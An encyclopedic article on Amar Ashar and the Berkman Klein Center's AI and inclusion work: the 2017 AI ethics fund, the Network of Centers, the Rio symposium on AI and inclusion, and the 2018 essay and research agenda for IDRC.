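# Amar Ashar and the AI and Inclusion Research at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center

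## The Initiative, the Network of Centers and Ashar's role

Amar Ashar, a researcher in technology governance, joined what is now Harvard University's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society in 2007. In 2017 the centre and the MIT Media Lab began the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, a large programme on artificial intelligence (AI). One strand concerned inclusion, meaning who shares in AI's benefits, who bears its harms, and who takes part in designing and governing it. Ashar worked on that strand and wrote for it. Much of its reach came from the older Global Network of Internet and Society Research Centers (the Network of Centers), which the Berkman Klein Center had helped to start and Ashar had helped to build.

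### A fund and a research programme

The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative combined research with grant-making. Its stated purpose was for automated systems to serve "fairness, human autonomy, and justice". Its "anchor institutions", the Berkman Klein Center and the MIT Media Lab, ran their own projects, and a fund paid for those and for projects elsewhere. Urs Gasser, the Center's executive director, complained in The Harvard Crimson's *Get Smart* that AI developments often came "in the absence of broader conversations about societal impact, discrimination, fairness, and inclusion".

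The donors announced the $27 million fund on 10 January 2017. According to Omidyar Network's *MIT Media Lab and Harvard’s Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions* (2017), LinkedIn founder Reid Hoffman and Omidyar Network, the investment firm of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam, each committed $10 million. The Knight Foundation, which supports journalism, committed $5 million, and the Hewlett Foundation and the investor Jim Pallotta committed $1 million each.

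Five years later Etulain, Barry and Horváth, who evaluated the Initiative for its fiscal manager, the Miami Foundation, gave the amount raised by 2017 as $26 million. Their donor list replaces Omidyar Network with Luminate, another Omidyar organisation, and omits Pallotta, whose $1 million equals the difference between the two totals. It is unclear whether he never paid or was just left off the list. The Berkman Klein Center's *The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund Commits $7.6 Million* still listed him as a contributor in July 2017.

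The first grants, announced that July, totalled $7.6 million, of which the two anchors received $5.9 million. According to MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund commits $7.6M to projects*, the other $1.7 million went to seven organisations. Data & Society (2017), a New York research institute and one of the seven, listed the others as AI Now in New York, Access Now in Brussels, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, England, the FAT ML conference on fairness in machine learning, the Digital Asia Hub in Hong Kong, and the Institute for Technology and Society of Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio). The last two matter most here because both worked within the Network of Centers.

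From October 2017 a steering committee of 18 people, six of whom could vote, advised on the choice of grantees. It hired a director, Tim Hwang, who selected projects together with the two anchors. Etulain and colleagues describe the intended style as a "Silicon Valley mindset", with quick decisions and little formal procedure. The fund distributed money in three ways.

| Route | Awards | Total | Recipients |
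|---|---|---|---|
| Annual grants | 5 | $14,482,436 | Berkman Klein Center (2017–2019) and MIT Media Lab (2017–2018) |
| Network grants | 29 | $8,093,448 | Organisations that the director or the anchors found through their contacts |
| Challenge Fund | 7 | $750,000 | Winners of an open call on AI and the news in 2019 |

("Network" in the second row refers to those contacts, not to the Network of Centers.) The three routes total about $23 million, which had gone to 39 grantees for 42 projects by 2022. The two anchors received about 62 per cent of the money, and academic institutions, including the anchors, received 80 per cent. The evaluators counted six grantees outside the United States, with two each in South America, Asia and the United Kingdom and none in Africa.

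At the launch, the Berkman Klein Center wrote that it was not planning an open call for funding, though it welcomed discussions with any institution working in the field. The only open competition, held in 2019, was about news. Before then, an organisation unknown to the director and the anchors would have had trouble getting funding, and such organisations were presumably most common in the places the inclusion work focused on.

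### Inclusion as a theme

From the start, the donors thought the fund might take up a question they headed "Expanding the table", among others: how to bring a range of constituencies into building AI tools and analysing their social effects. In the programme that followed, the Berkman Klein Center organised its research around three "use cases", or fields in which automated systems were coming into use: autonomous vehicles, criminal and social justice, and media and information quality. Researchers were to examine several common themes in each field, including diversity and inclusion, global governance and the transparency of AI systems.

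The use cases led to recognisable products. The Berkman Klein Center's *Annual Report Academic Year 2017–2018* (2020) records that the justice group published an open letter to the Massachusetts legislature about risk assessment tools, which courts use to estimate, for instance, how likely a defendant is to offend again. The vehicles group sent introductory policy primers to more than 75 experts, and the media group built tools for tracking media manipulation. A theme such as inclusion has no obvious product of this kind. Applying it to a risk assessment tool would mean asking whether the tool made things worse for people the courts already treated badly, and whether those people had any part in the decision to adopt it.

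The first grant announcement shows the same ranking. The Center tied its share of the money to the three use cases. It said further "projects and activities" would address problems common to all three, such as global governance and how AI may reinforce bias against underserved groups, but it gave no separate sum for this work.

Inclusion did acquire activities of its own, mostly through the Network of Centers. In the body of the 2017–18 annual report, the section on the Initiative covers the three use cases and global governance. The inclusion work appears ten pages later, in the entry on the Network, with the Rio de Janeiro symposium of November 2017 as its main event. This placement makes sense because a study of who gets left out of AI needed people outside Massachusetts, and the Network could supply them.

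The label changed as the work went on. In February 2018, in an announcement that the blog beSpacific republished, the Center spoke of a "Diversity and Inclusion track". A year later, in the Berkman Klein Center's *2018-2019 Annual Report* (2020), this had become the "global governance and inclusion track", so that two of the original themes now formed one stream. The combination tilted the work towards governments. On the Berkman Klein Center's archived page *AI: Global Governance and Inclusion*, the stream has three guiding questions:

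- How can the information asymmetry between technologists and policymakers (the gap in what each side knows about AI systems) be made smaller?
- Which instruments of governance, including those from earlier global problems, can apply to AI?
- How can academics help to build a forum for debate about global AI governance?

All three questions are about equipping policymakers. The Center's stated goal was "a more inclusive future," but none of the questions is about what an affected community might want from an AI system or who should speak for it. The Center drew the questions from its dealings with national and international policymakers, which probably explains the slant.

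The Initiative later regrouped its work into AI and justice, information quality, and "autonomy and interaction", which covered the moral intuitions people bring to automated systems. Inclusion was again not a separate domain. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative*, it remains a strong emphasis across all the work, above all the inclusion of people in the Global South, the usual term in this literature for the poorer parts of the world.

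### The Network of Centers

The Network began in 2012 with a symposium at Harvard on internet-driven change. The Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin (HIIG) co-hosted the symposium with seven other centres, according to HIIG's *Towards a Global Network of Internet and Society Centers* (2013). The Nexa Center in Turin describes itself as one of eight founding members. The founders shared a sense that research on the internet and society lacked international coordination.

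The Berkman Klein Center incubated the Network, and coordination then rotated among its members. ITS Rio's *Global Network of Internet & Society Research Centers Roadmap 2017-18* lists HIIG as coordinator from 2012 to 2014, the Nexa Center from 2014 to 2016, and ITS Rio for 2017 and 2018. Under the Network's guiding principles, the administrative lead alternates to express collaboration and diversity, with allowance for differences in members' resources. Much later, the Network acquired its first independent hub, as a member of its leadership writes in *Global Network of Internet & Society Centers*.

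The Network was more a loose association of institutes than an organisation with a programme. Each centre kept sole control of its own research agenda, a steering committee of directors from the founding centres guided the Network, and decisions needed only "rough consensus". The Network took no formal positions on policy. It also cost little to run. The Nexa Center had €80,000 for its Network activities up to 2016, from the Compagnia di San Paolo foundation. The symposium in Rio would be a demanding project for such a group.

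Membership grew quickly. ITS Rio counted more than 70 participants in its roadmap. The figure was almost 80 in HIIG's *Artificial Intelligence and Inclusion Symposium*, the advance notice for the November 2017 meeting, and more than 80 in the Center's annual report for that academic year. But the members were unevenly distributed. Culture Digitally's *Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society* puts the membership at about 60 centres in 34 countries, with more than half in Europe and only one, Research ICT Africa in Cape Town, in sub-Saharan Africa. That total is lower than the Network's own, but even if every missing centre were outside Europe, Europe would still have well over a third of the members. The network could widen a conversation that Harvard and MIT would otherwise have held among themselves, but it was far from representing the populations whose exclusion it meant to discuss.

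ITS Rio put AI first among the research topics it proposed for its term as coordinator, and pointed to the Harvard and MIT project as an opportunity for the Network's members. By the summer of 2017, it was coordinating the Network, held one of the fund's first grants, and was preparing to host the symposium with the Berkman Klein Center.

### Ashar at the Center

Early in his work at Harvard, Ashar was General Manager of Special Initiatives, according to a biography at Digitally Connected, a project on young people and digital media that the Center ran with UNICEF. He built up the Center's circle of collaborators through events, communications and selected projects, including the Network of Centers and Media Cloud, a system for collecting and analysing online news. He was also studying for a master's degree in public administration at the Harvard Kennedy School.

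In September 2016, Ashar, Robert Faris and Gasser published *Networked Policy Making Avenues*, on the role academics can play in digital policy. *Understanding Harmful Speech Online*, which the Center also lists under Ashar's name, came out that December and covers the state of research on the subject.

The policy paper influenced the Network's plans. In the roadmap, ITS Rio quoted its view that policymaking now "involves a greater variety of actors and voices", who often work together in informal networks. The roadmap then sets out separate ways for academics to work with policymakers, the press, civil society and companies. One was a "rapid response mechanism" through which centres would send evidence to a country debating a bill, showing what a similar measure had done in their own countries. The inclusion strand later tried something similar for AI. The paper's influence on the roadmap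 is the clearest sign that Ashar's research affected the Network, although the paper had three authors and it is unclear whose idea it was.

OpenUM's *Amar Ashar*, a later biography, describes him as a senior researcher who works on networked policymaking, better information for decision makers, and harmful and hateful speech online, and who also manages "strategic and emerging efforts" at the Center. The Berkman Klein Center's *Governance of Technology & the Internet* lists him as an affiliate, a looser tie than a staff post. Ashar himself is the source for the title of assistant director of research. He also gives his position as affiliate, and says his work on AI ethics at the Center has a particular emphasis on global inclusion.

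It is unclear whether Ashar led the inclusion strand, because no statement of his role in it from those years has turned up. The Berkman Klein Center's page about him links him to the project *AI: Global Governance and Inclusion*, six other projects and two of the strand's 2018 essays, which is good evidence that he took part. The project's archived page lists a team of only two, Gasser and Sandra Cortesi, a faculty associate of the Center. His absence from that list is limited evidence against his having had a role, because the newest item on the page dates from February 2021 and the list may show only who still had a tie to the Center when it closed the project.

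Most of the surviving documents from the time are signed collectively. The title page of *IDRC Global Symposium on AI & Inclusion Outputs* (2018), a package of research questions and session notes for a Canadian development funder, lists the Berkman Klein Center as the author. The opening memo mentions two outside scholars, Nishant Shah and Ansaf Salleb-Aouissi, but no staff members. When Bottino, the director of projects at ITS Rio, wrote to the Network to present the results online, she signed on behalf of "The BKC/ITS Teams".

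In its 2017–18 annual report, the Center names the Cyberlaw Clinic, in which Harvard law students do legal work for real clients, as the leader of the justice use case. In the passages on inclusion, it refers only to "our" efforts. The people it names there are Gasser and two fellows, Chinmayi Arun and Malavika Jayaram, who spoke on the subject at the Internet Governance Forum in Geneva in December 2017. The following year, the Center credited the policy work to the "global governance and inclusion team" without naming its members.

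Gasser is therefore more likely to have led the strand, since he was executive director, spoke about it publicly and is listed on the project page as a team member. Ashar worked on it and brought about ten years' experience of building the kind of network it depended on. He may well have run it day to day, which would fit both biographies, though neither mentions AI.

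## The Rio de Janeiro symposium of November 2017

The Global Symposium on AI and Inclusion took place from 8 to 10 November 2017 at the Museum of Tomorrow, a science museum in Rio de Janeiro. By the second morning, the organisers were asking in their slides whether inclusion was the right aim. The alternative was self-determination, in which the people a system affects decide whether and how anyone uses it on them.

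### The participants and the programme

ITS Rio and the Berkman Klein Center organised the meeting for the Network of Centers. ITS Rio's *Global Symposium* lists three funders: the Initiative's own fund, Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) and the Open Society Foundations, the philanthropic network that George Soros founded.

About 170 people attended. The Berkman Klein Center's output package for IDRC reports that they came from more than 40 countries, but the center's *Charting a Roadmap to Ensure AI Benefits All* gives "more than 20 nations." The lower figure is probably an early, cautious count, since that page reads like a first report on the event. Every region was represented, as Reisdorf (2017) noted in *Bibi Reisdorf at the Global AI & Inclusion Symposium*, but Western perspectives still outnumbered the rest and few participants came from China. The session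 notes name dozens of speakers but not Ashar, so his role at the meeting is unclear.

The organisers surveyed participants beforehand, and Sandra Cortesi and ITS Rio's Ronaldo Lemos presented the results at the start of the first session. They used DotPlot, a Berkman Klein Center tool that shows each person as a dot and rearranges the dots according to the answers. Clicking on a dot showed that person's replies and sometimes a way to contact them, as Cortesi explained a month later at the Internet Governance Forum's *WS241 Artificial Intelligence and Inclusion* (2017). Participants most wanted to find collaborators, hear about innovative projects and learn the state of research around the world. They spent much of the meeting working out what inclusion should mean, although this was not among their top three aims.

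HIIG warned in its advance notice that few people would be expert in both AI and inclusion. The first day of the programme was for shared concepts, the second for applying them and the third for action. On the second day, the participants split into five groups in the morning on the forces that drive AI and five in the afternoon on areas of application.

| Group | Main concern | A case from the discussion |
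|---|---|---|
| User expectations | Many users in the Global South have no clear idea what to expect of AI | A Brazilian transport app sent passengers into a dangerous neighbourhood, where they were killed |
| Algorithms and design | Who gets to define fairness | COMPAS, a US risk assessment tool |
| Data and infrastructure | Exploitation or exclusion | Facebook's Free Basics in India |
| Business models | Whether AI can benefit all sides, and the ethics of personalised prices | Background checks at Snapp, an Iranian ride service, that failed to protect women from rape by drivers |
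| Law and governance | AI has no standard legal definition | Judges in Kenya and the United States using tools they do not understand |
| Work | Effects depend on the place | Uber driving, which empowers workers in Egypt but is mostly a stopgap in the United States |
| Health | Which parts of care need a human | Nepalese girls missing school because of a taboo on menstruation, which a model might read as illness |
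| Education | Whether the poor will get machines while the rich keep teachers | Opposition from teachers' unions in Liberia |
| Social inclusion | Fixed categories in code, changing identities in life | Databases that allow only two genders |
| Humanitarian crises | Faster aid, but also a risk of abuse | Satellite images used to tell arson from wildfire |

In both the Nepalese and Brazilian cases, the system lacks a fact that any local person would know, and a more powerful model trained on the same data would still lack it. This is a good practical argument for involving local people, and it doesn't depend on a theory of justice. But the group on algorithms complained that the same few cases kept coming up, and that too few came from the Global South to show what fairness would look like there.

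In *Artificial Intelligence and Inclusion Symposium – Rio de Janeiro*, Fieseler (2017) described a position paper he had presented at the meeting, in which he argued that market forces, not philanthropic ideals, drive AI. On this view, companies will adopt a proposal for inclusion only if it gives them a reason to or someone compels them.

### Two keynotes

Ansaf Salleb-Aouissi, a computer scientist at Columbia University, reminded the audience that AI dates from the 1950s and that old methods are still at work in new products. She then described how machine-learning systems come to discriminate, and proposed four tasks for making AI more inclusive:

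- **Develop knowledge.** Teach more people about AI, to narrow the digital divide.
- **Decipher models.** Build a rigorous science of interpretability, so that people can tell why a model gave the answer it did.
- **De-identify data.** Anonymise what goes into the algorithms, to protect privacy.
- **De-bias data and algorithms.** Find and treat bias in the data or correct for it in the algorithm, and reduce human bias in collecting and analysing data.

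Engineers and teachers could start on all four at once. The next day, the group on algorithms objected to the last one, arguing that "un-biasing" makes no sense because everyone and everything has some bias. Even so, a developer can find that a system makes more errors for one group of people, and reduce them, without believing in a perfectly neutral dataset. But someone must still choose which errors matter most, and Salleb-Aouissi's list includes no procedure for that.

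Nishant Shah, a co-founder of the Centre for Internet and Society in Bangalore, spoke from a humanities perspective. He objected to the "and" in "AI and inclusion" because it separates technology from people, as if the two had developed independently. He argued that this separation leads to three misleading stories. The first treats AI and inclusion as innocent partners, which hides the history of exclusion in both. The second presents AI as a saviour that will work once engineers have trained the mistakes out of it, and the third presents it as an evil force that bypasses humans altogether.

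Shah described a programme in India that trained upper-caste women as midwives. They refused to treat lower-caste women, so a measure meant to include women created a new way of excluding some of them. He also discussed a T-shirt sold on Amazon with a slogan that encouraged rape, which a program had produced by adding verbs to "Keep Calm and". In HackerNoon's *The Real Danger of Artificial Intelligence*, another participant blames bad data and poor rules, since the program's list of verbs included "rape". Shah blamed both people and the machine, which seems the better explanation. Removing that verb would have prevented the shirt, but the seller had also chosen to offer designs that no one had looked at.

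Shah wanted to replace "AI and inclusion" with "inclusive intelligence". In his framing, AI and inclusion shape each other, and inclusion is something people keep negotiating rather than a fixed target. He also contrasted probability with possibility. He thought both AI and the politics of inclusion work from what is already known, and he wanted room for futures that cannot be predicted from it. He describes the problem more clearly than the solution. It is hard to see what a developer or a ministry would do differently after adopting "inclusive intelligence", whereas Salleb-Aouissi's tasks could go straight into a work plan.

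### The airport scanner

Sasha Costanza-Chock, who worked on civic media at MIT, raised a case that shows the limits of such a work plan. At American airports, an officer selects "male" or "female" before a passenger enters a millimetre-wave scanner. Reisdorf explains that software trained on typical male and female bodies then checks for possible hidden objects. If the passenger's body fits neither pattern, the machine marks the difference as suspicious and an officer searches the passenger by hand, even if the passenger is carrying nothing.

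Costanza-Chock considered whether the operators could add intersex and gender-nonconforming people to the database or train their officers better, but also suggested that "maybe we shouldn't have the system at all."

Adding people to the database is inclusion in the ordinary technical sense, and it might well reduce false alarms. It would also mean collecting body scans from the people the scanner had flagged, so that it could inspect them more accurately. An audit like the one Joy Buolamwini was carrying out on facial recognition, which compares error rates across combinations of race and gender, could measure the improvement, but no audit could determine whether the scanner should be there. Costanza-Chock therefore wanted a fair procedure as well as fair results, with the people most affected having a say in whether they take part.

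The example is also a difficult case for self-determination. Security checks are meant to protect everyone on the aircraft, so a group that refused the scanner would need a different check, and other passengers would reasonably want a say in choosing it.

### Free Basics and access on poor terms

Free Basics was an app from Facebook and other companies that gave people free use of internet services the companies had picked. India rejected it. According to the session notes, the reason was a view of the app as digital colonialism, in which a foreign company supplies a service and exploits the people who use it. Pranesh Prakash, of the Bangalore centre that Shah had helped to found, asked whether it is better to be included but exploited, or left out but not exploited.

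Many in the group on data and infrastructure felt stuck between the two. One unattributed view in the notes was that it is better to be "data colonized", because then "you get access and you're part of the debate". A related view was that people cannot know what they are missing until they take part. The group on social inclusion was more concerned about consent, since people could become sources of data for Facebook merely because of where they were born.

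The case for accepting poor terms is strongest if poor access leads to better access, since someone who is online, even on Facebook's terms, can compare services, complain and organise. But if the free selection becomes the whole internet for its users, they have little chance of discovering what else there is, and the case is at its weakest. The disagreement depends on which of these happens, and the notes contain no evidence from countries that accepted the app.

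India's decision also shows a difficulty with the alternative. The country exercised self-determination, but most of the people who would have used a free service were not the ones who refused it.

### From inclusion to self-determination

The organisers put the argument on a slide headed "From Inclusion to Self-Determination?" at the start of the second day. Its first part was that Western values shape both AI systems and the debate about their bias, so joining that debate means accepting someone else's terms. The second was that inclusion burdens under-represented communities, who have to "perform" it by turning up, explaining themselves and supplying data. If they could instead decide on the systems that affect them, they could refuse those systems, a choice that inclusion does not offer.

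The group on law reached a similar view, arguing that a right to an explanation, then the most discussed legal remedy, would not be enough for people to determine their own affairs, because someone can understand why a machine turned them down and still have no power over it. In Geneva that December, Malavika Jayaram of the Digital Asia Hub said that, for her, the most powerful idea in the Rio discussions was a "right of self-determination" over how AI systems represent people.

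The weak point in the right to self-determination is who exercises it. Participants in the social inclusion group admitted that academics and campaigners often speak for communities that cannot hold them to account. The notes also mention cameras at Iranian junctions that monitor traffic and check who is wearing a hijab. A country that controls its own technology may use it against women, so national self-determination could mean very little for them.

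In *The Limits of Global Inclusion in AI Development*, Chan, Okolo and colleagues (2021) took the doubt about inclusion further, arguing that including under-represented groups changes little unless power also shifts. They tested this argument on two common forms of inclusion. They criticized company practice and did not discuss the Rio meeting.

One was data labelling, or tagging images and text so that models can learn from them. It brings people in poorer countries into AI, but at the lowest level. Workers for Samasource, a labelling company, earned about $8 a day while the company made $19 million in 2019. Labellers gain few skills, often do not know what their work is for, and have no route to better jobs. The pay comparison is weakened by leaving out the company's costs and the number of workers, and Chan and colleagues concede that $8 may be a living wage in some places. Their point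 about the lack of a route to better jobs does not depend on the pay comparison.

The other was the research laboratory abroad. Of 62 AI laboratories belonging to Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft, 68 per cent were abroad, but 68 per cent of the staff worked in the United States. Chan and colleagues conclude that the foreign offices were half as populated on average. If both percentages describe the same laboratories, the average foreign laboratory had less than a quarter of the staff of the average American one, a much larger gap. Only four of the laboratories were in Africa. Directors often came from other industry posts abroad, and few leaders or staff were local.

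Chan and colleagues suggest that poorer countries adopt an industrial policy for AI, much as South Korea built up its own electronics industry using trade protection and subsidies. This would include state investment in education and infrastructure, money for domestic developers, and limits on what foreign firms may do or earn. They warn that such policies can fail badly where skills and state capacity are lacking. They also acknowledge that their view was limited because all four of them worked and had studied at North American institutions. Okolo later restated the argument in a book chapter, *Addressing global inequity in AI development* (2023).

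At Rio, Costanza-Chock wanted affected people to have the power to refuse a system. Chan and colleagues mainly want poorer countries to build and own systems and keep the profits, but a country that achieved this could still install the same airport scanner.

### The case for inclusion

Some harms do consist of being left out. In Rio, Lucas Santana of Desabafo Social, a Brazilian social-justice group, showed that a search for "family" on the picture library Shutterstock returned white families, and that black families appeared only in a search for "black family". The group's videos led some companies to change their algorithms or how they communicated. Better representation fixes most of this problem because people want to appear in the search results, whereas nobody wants to appear in an airport scanner's database for its own sake. The two cases suggest that inclusion works when people want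 what a system gives them, and fails when the system does something to them that they would rather avoid.

Chan and colleagues also supply evidence for this side. They cite research in which image classifiers recognised bridegrooms from Ethiopia and Pakistan less accurately than American ones, and they call representative data crucial. They object to inclusion that is limited to low-level roles, and want local people in senior management too. They quote Masakhane, a network of African language researchers, which rejects "shallow engagement of Africans as only data generators or consumers".

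Taking part can also give people power they lacked. The members of Masakhane could make that demand because they were already researchers. GovAI's *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions* applies similar reasoning to states. It argues that AI capabilities spread, so rules will eventually need the support of countries that have little AI now, and that those countries are more likely to support rules they helped to write.

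This is the best answer to the Rio critique, and also a respectable argument for the position of the participants who preferred poor access. It holds only if people who enter on bad terms can later change those terms. Masakhane's members had skills that others needed, but a labeller whom a platform can quickly replace, or a user of a free app, has much less to bargain with.

### Disputes over money, regulation and partners

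Kathleen Siminyu, of the Kenyan company Africa's Talking, said that African developers had plenty of ideas but lacked capital. Someone she knew of was building language software for Swahili, but only as a "pet project" because it had no funding. Others replied that culture held developers back more than lack of money did. Siminyu's own account supports both views, since schooling and custom also seem to determine who becomes an engineer. Many Kenyan girls attend schools that do not teach physics, which rules out an engineering degree, and even her group for women in machine learning had more men than women.

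On the last day, Alison Gillwald of Research ICT Africa and Chinmayi Arun of the Centre for Communication Governance in Delhi disagreed about whether internet governance was a good model for AI. Gillwald wanted robust regulation and thought the open internet lacked it. Arun found the model helpful, though she wanted investment in the Global South to include people and points of view as well as money. In Geneva she explained that the internet's architecture had favoured the Global North and caused problems elsewhere, so researchers from the South should get involved in AI's architecture early. Because she drew on the internet's failures as well as its successes, her view was closer to Gillwald's than the notes suggest. Members of the Geneva audience were closer still. One asked what people would be included in, given who owned AI, and another was surprised that nobody had mentioned regulation.

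Participants also disagreed about working with powerful companies. UNICEF's Jennie Bernstein described using image recognition to detect malnutrition, and Facebook's Bruno Magrani described maps that guided aid after floods in Peru. Costanza-Chock objected to judging such projects one at a time, arguing that an aid agency that worked with Palantir on something harmless was still supporting a data company that supplied risk systems in combat zones.

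### The last day's proposals

On the final day the participants proposed action of three kinds:

- **Network building.** A mailing list, regional leaders, local versions of the symposium, an open collection of case studies, and a map of who was missing from the discussion.
- **Research.** A shared lexicon of AI terms, a study of how governments use sensitive open data, and a quick way to assess the ethics of an algorithm during its design.
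- **Policy.** Taking evidence to United Nations agencies in person, and an ethical oath for engineers.

They also carried over larger ideas from earlier sessions, such as a legal definition of AI, a requirement that every AI system comply with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and a public collection of training data. Mozilla had already started one, Common Voice, which gathers speech recordings for anyone to use.

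The notes include no budget or deadline for any of these proposals and seldom list who would do the work, so the cheap ones had by far the best chance of being carried out. The most distinctive idea of the meeting had been to let a community refuse a system, but none of the last day's proposals would have allowed this.

At least one local event followed. Bottino (2018) sent the results to the Network in *Global Symposium on AI & Inclusion Outputs Package*. Alex Gakuru replied from Nairobi that a women's machine-learning group had just held a Kenyan meeting on AI and inclusion and had found the materials very useful. He thanked Siminyu for "keeping the AI flame burning in Africa".

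## The essay and research agenda of 2018

On 22 February 2018, three months after the Rio meeting, Ashar and Sandra Cortesi published an essay on why inclusion matters, and the Berkman Klein Center launched a website on the same subject. The Center also turned the Rio discussions into a package of research questions for IDRC, one of the meeting's funders. IDRC published its own research agenda that April. Of these, only the essay lists Ashar as an author.

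### The argument of the essay

In the Berkman Klein Center's *Why Inclusion Matters for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Ashar and Cortesi begin with what AI could do for poorer countries. It could lower the cost of medical care and improve the results where good care is expensive or hard to get. Where some areas get far fewer public services than others, it could help governments spend limited money well and reach the people most in need. It could also give governments and aid organisations early warning of crises in places with political or economic strife.

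Small examples of all this already existed. *Artificial intelligence and human development* (Smith and Neupane, 2018), IDRC's agenda, describes software from Makerere University in Uganda that looks for malaria in blood samples. It did better than antibody tests, which give many false positives, and clinics could use it without staff trained to read samples. After a dengue epidemic in 2011, Punjab in Pakistan got a warning system that tracks outbreaks by analysing news sites and calls to a hotline. In South Africa, which has 11 official languages, researchers were working on machine translation of government services.

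These cases are good evidence that AI can do such tasks, but weaker evidence that the people most in need will benefit. A correct diagnosis helps only if the clinic has the drugs, and a warning only if someone acts on it. Ashar and Cortesi then make a similar point, that a technology's promise always differs from its use in complicated places. Smith and Neupane give the example of self-driving cars. Companies mostly design and test them on good roads with clear markings and orderly traffic, so the cars would probably do badly in parts of the Global South.

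Ashar and Cortesi fear that without "thoughtful intervention", AI may worsen economic, social and political imbalances. They list many lines along which this could happen, including race, gender, religion, age, location and education.

This is a different worry from the gap between promise and use, because a system that works well for people who already have good services makes inequality worse, whereas one that fails everywhere wastes money. Smith and Neupane explain that inequality grows because AI makes many activities, good and bad, much cheaper, but only people with the skills, data and computing power can take advantage. Their term "AI divide" refers to the gap between people who can design and deploy AI and those who cannot. The Harvard Business School AI Institute used the same phrase when it recommended Ashar and Cortesi's essay.

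According to the Michael Dukakis Institute's *Why Inclusion Matters for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a short summary of the essay, Ashar and Cortesi also discuss cases of exclusion and bias and raise questions about transparency, accountability, privacy and safety. They call for a wider dialogue that includes the people bias is most likely to affect. This seems a modest remedy for such a large fear, because a company or ministry can take part in a dialogue without changing its plans.

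### The website

Harvard Law School announced the site, AIandInclusion.org, as a set of resources on preventing bias and bringing more diverse views into AI. The site had a reading list, lessons from Rio, short video interviews with experts, and a list of research questions with possible interventions for each stage of a system's development. The announcement described AI as still "largely the province of a few large companies and powerful nations", and the resources as only a starting point. The site was probably most useful to researchers, since the recommendations for next steps addressed them.

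### The question matrix

The questions in the package for IDRC came from the Rio sessions and from group activities in which all the participants could contribute. The Berkman Klein Center sorted them into a matrix of about 250 entries, with the stages of an AI system along the top:

- **Design** covers the technical plan, such as what data to collect and for whom the system is intended, and also the design of the rules that will govern it.
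- **Development** is the building of the system.
- **Deployment** is its distribution and use, from a single town to the whole world.
- **Evaluation** is the study of its effects on different people.

Down the side are five kinds of intervention. One question from each row, in slightly simpler words, shows how the sorting works.

| Intervention | What it covers | A question from the row | Stage |
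|---|---|---|---|
| Defining | Basic concepts | How do we include people who do not want to be included? | Design |
| Bridge-building | Networks and infrastructure | Who are the major players in AI, and how can we support grassroots projects? | Evaluation |
| Educating | Teaching about AI, and AI's effects on teaching | Who will train the trainers in developing countries? | Design |
| Policy-making | Principles, laws and regulation | Should people have a right to be excluded from a world controlled by AI? | Deployment |
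| Tool-building | Making and using AI tools | How can we build tools that autocrats cannot easily turn to their own ends? | Design |

The questions on defining and policy-making both concern refusal, which was central to the argument for self-determination. At the design stage, a development team has to decide what inclusion means for someone who doesn't want it. At deployment, a legislature could create a legal right to refuse. The best thing about the matrix is that it can divide a large worry into tasks for different people.

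It can also separate questions that belong together. The question of whether the wealth from AI will benefit society as a whole appears under defining and evaluation, and again, in almost the same words, under bridge-building and deployment, with nothing connecting the two entries. The Center did warn that no question was confined to its cell, and that there were many other ways to sort them.

The matrix's cell for defining and design has 19 entries, fewer than the cells for defining and evaluation (22) and tool-building and design (26). The Center nevertheless reported that the defining and design cell held the most questions, and attributed this to the participants' academic bent. Some entries contain more than one question, but tool-building and design still has more when these are counted separately. The Center may have been describing an earlier version of the matrix.

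The Center's account makes the participants look more theoretical than they were. Many of their questions were practical, such as which characteristics a model should take into account to reduce discrimination, or how to design AI for places with little data. Education got the least attention, with about two dozen entries in its row.

### Advice on method

In the package's opening memo, the Berkman Klein Center also advised on how to do the research. Much of this advice goes back to the last morning in Rio, when Juan Carlos De Martin of the Nexa Center asked the participants to consider the timing and grouping of solutions and how to get different disciplines to work together properly.

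The Center wanted specific solutions for specific types of problem. The Rio cases support this approach. The picture library needed different search results and the Brazilian transport app needed local knowledge, so a general programme against "AI bias" might not help with either.

The Center thought that people had to act on AI while research continued, because AI was developing faster than the debate about it and waiting could deepen existing divides. For example, a court could start checking a risk assessment tool for unequal errors while researchers were still arguing about the right definition of fairness. The advice is less convincing for decisions that are hard to undo, such as building a national database of faces, and the Center gave no rule for identifying such decisions.

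It also called for researchers from different regions to design studies together, because institutions in the Global North dominate research even on the Global South. It described this as especially important for questions about funding, AI education, global governance and how users' expectations vary from place to place. It suggested new partnerships, jointly written reading lists and syllabuses, and more money for under-represented developers.

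The matrix shows how limited such cooperation can be. People from many countries contributed questions, but the Center chose the categories and sorted the questions into them. Fuller cooperation would have let researchers in Nairobi or Delhi choose the categories.

### Breadth and gaps

The Center hardly ranked the questions in the matrix, so a funder with enough money for five projects would get little help in choosing which to support. It did pick out some "lower hanging fruit", such as a survey of who makes and uses AI around the world, because the answers would help with other questions.

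The agenda also has no measure of who benefits. One of its questions is how AI affects the most marginalised people and how to measure the benefit or harm, but the Center proposed no indicator, starting figures or comparison group. Without these, nobody could tell whether a project that attracted many users in a poor country had left its poorest people any better off.

The Berkman Klein Center kept the agenda broad because it wanted researchers to work on several goals at the same time, rather than divide them into short-term and long-term ones as research agendas usually do. It also meant the package as an input to IDRC's agenda, so it could reasonably leave budgets and deadlines to IDRC. But wanting researchers to work on several goals at once is a poor reason for not ranking the questions, because they can do that and still know which matters most.

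The Center said that religion and culture, the media, and the environmental effects of AI might need more research. It also said that its work under-represented the views of people with physical disabilities, people working in industry, and people in China, India and other major non-Western countries. India's inclusion is surprising, because Shah, Arun and Jayaram had been prominent in the discussions. The Center may have meant India as a producer of AI, since it listed the country among the "major players". It had already begun to address the gap on China by co-hosting a workshop in Beijing with Tsinghua University in December 2017.

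The gap on disability is the most awkward for a project on inclusion. In *Let's Avoid an Artificial Intelligentsia*, published on Data & Society's blog that October, Piracés (2018) recommended disability rights groups as a model because they had helped change building design rules so that more people could get in. He also warned that an "artificial intelligentsia" could end up discussing inclusion without the people who had most to lose, and the Center's own list of missing voices suggests that his concern was justified.

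### IDRC's agenda

IDRC treats the April 2018 paper as the start of its AI work, which later grew to include support for research on responsible AI. Smith and Neupane make 15 recommendations, five each on policy and regulation, on applications, and on infrastructure and skills.
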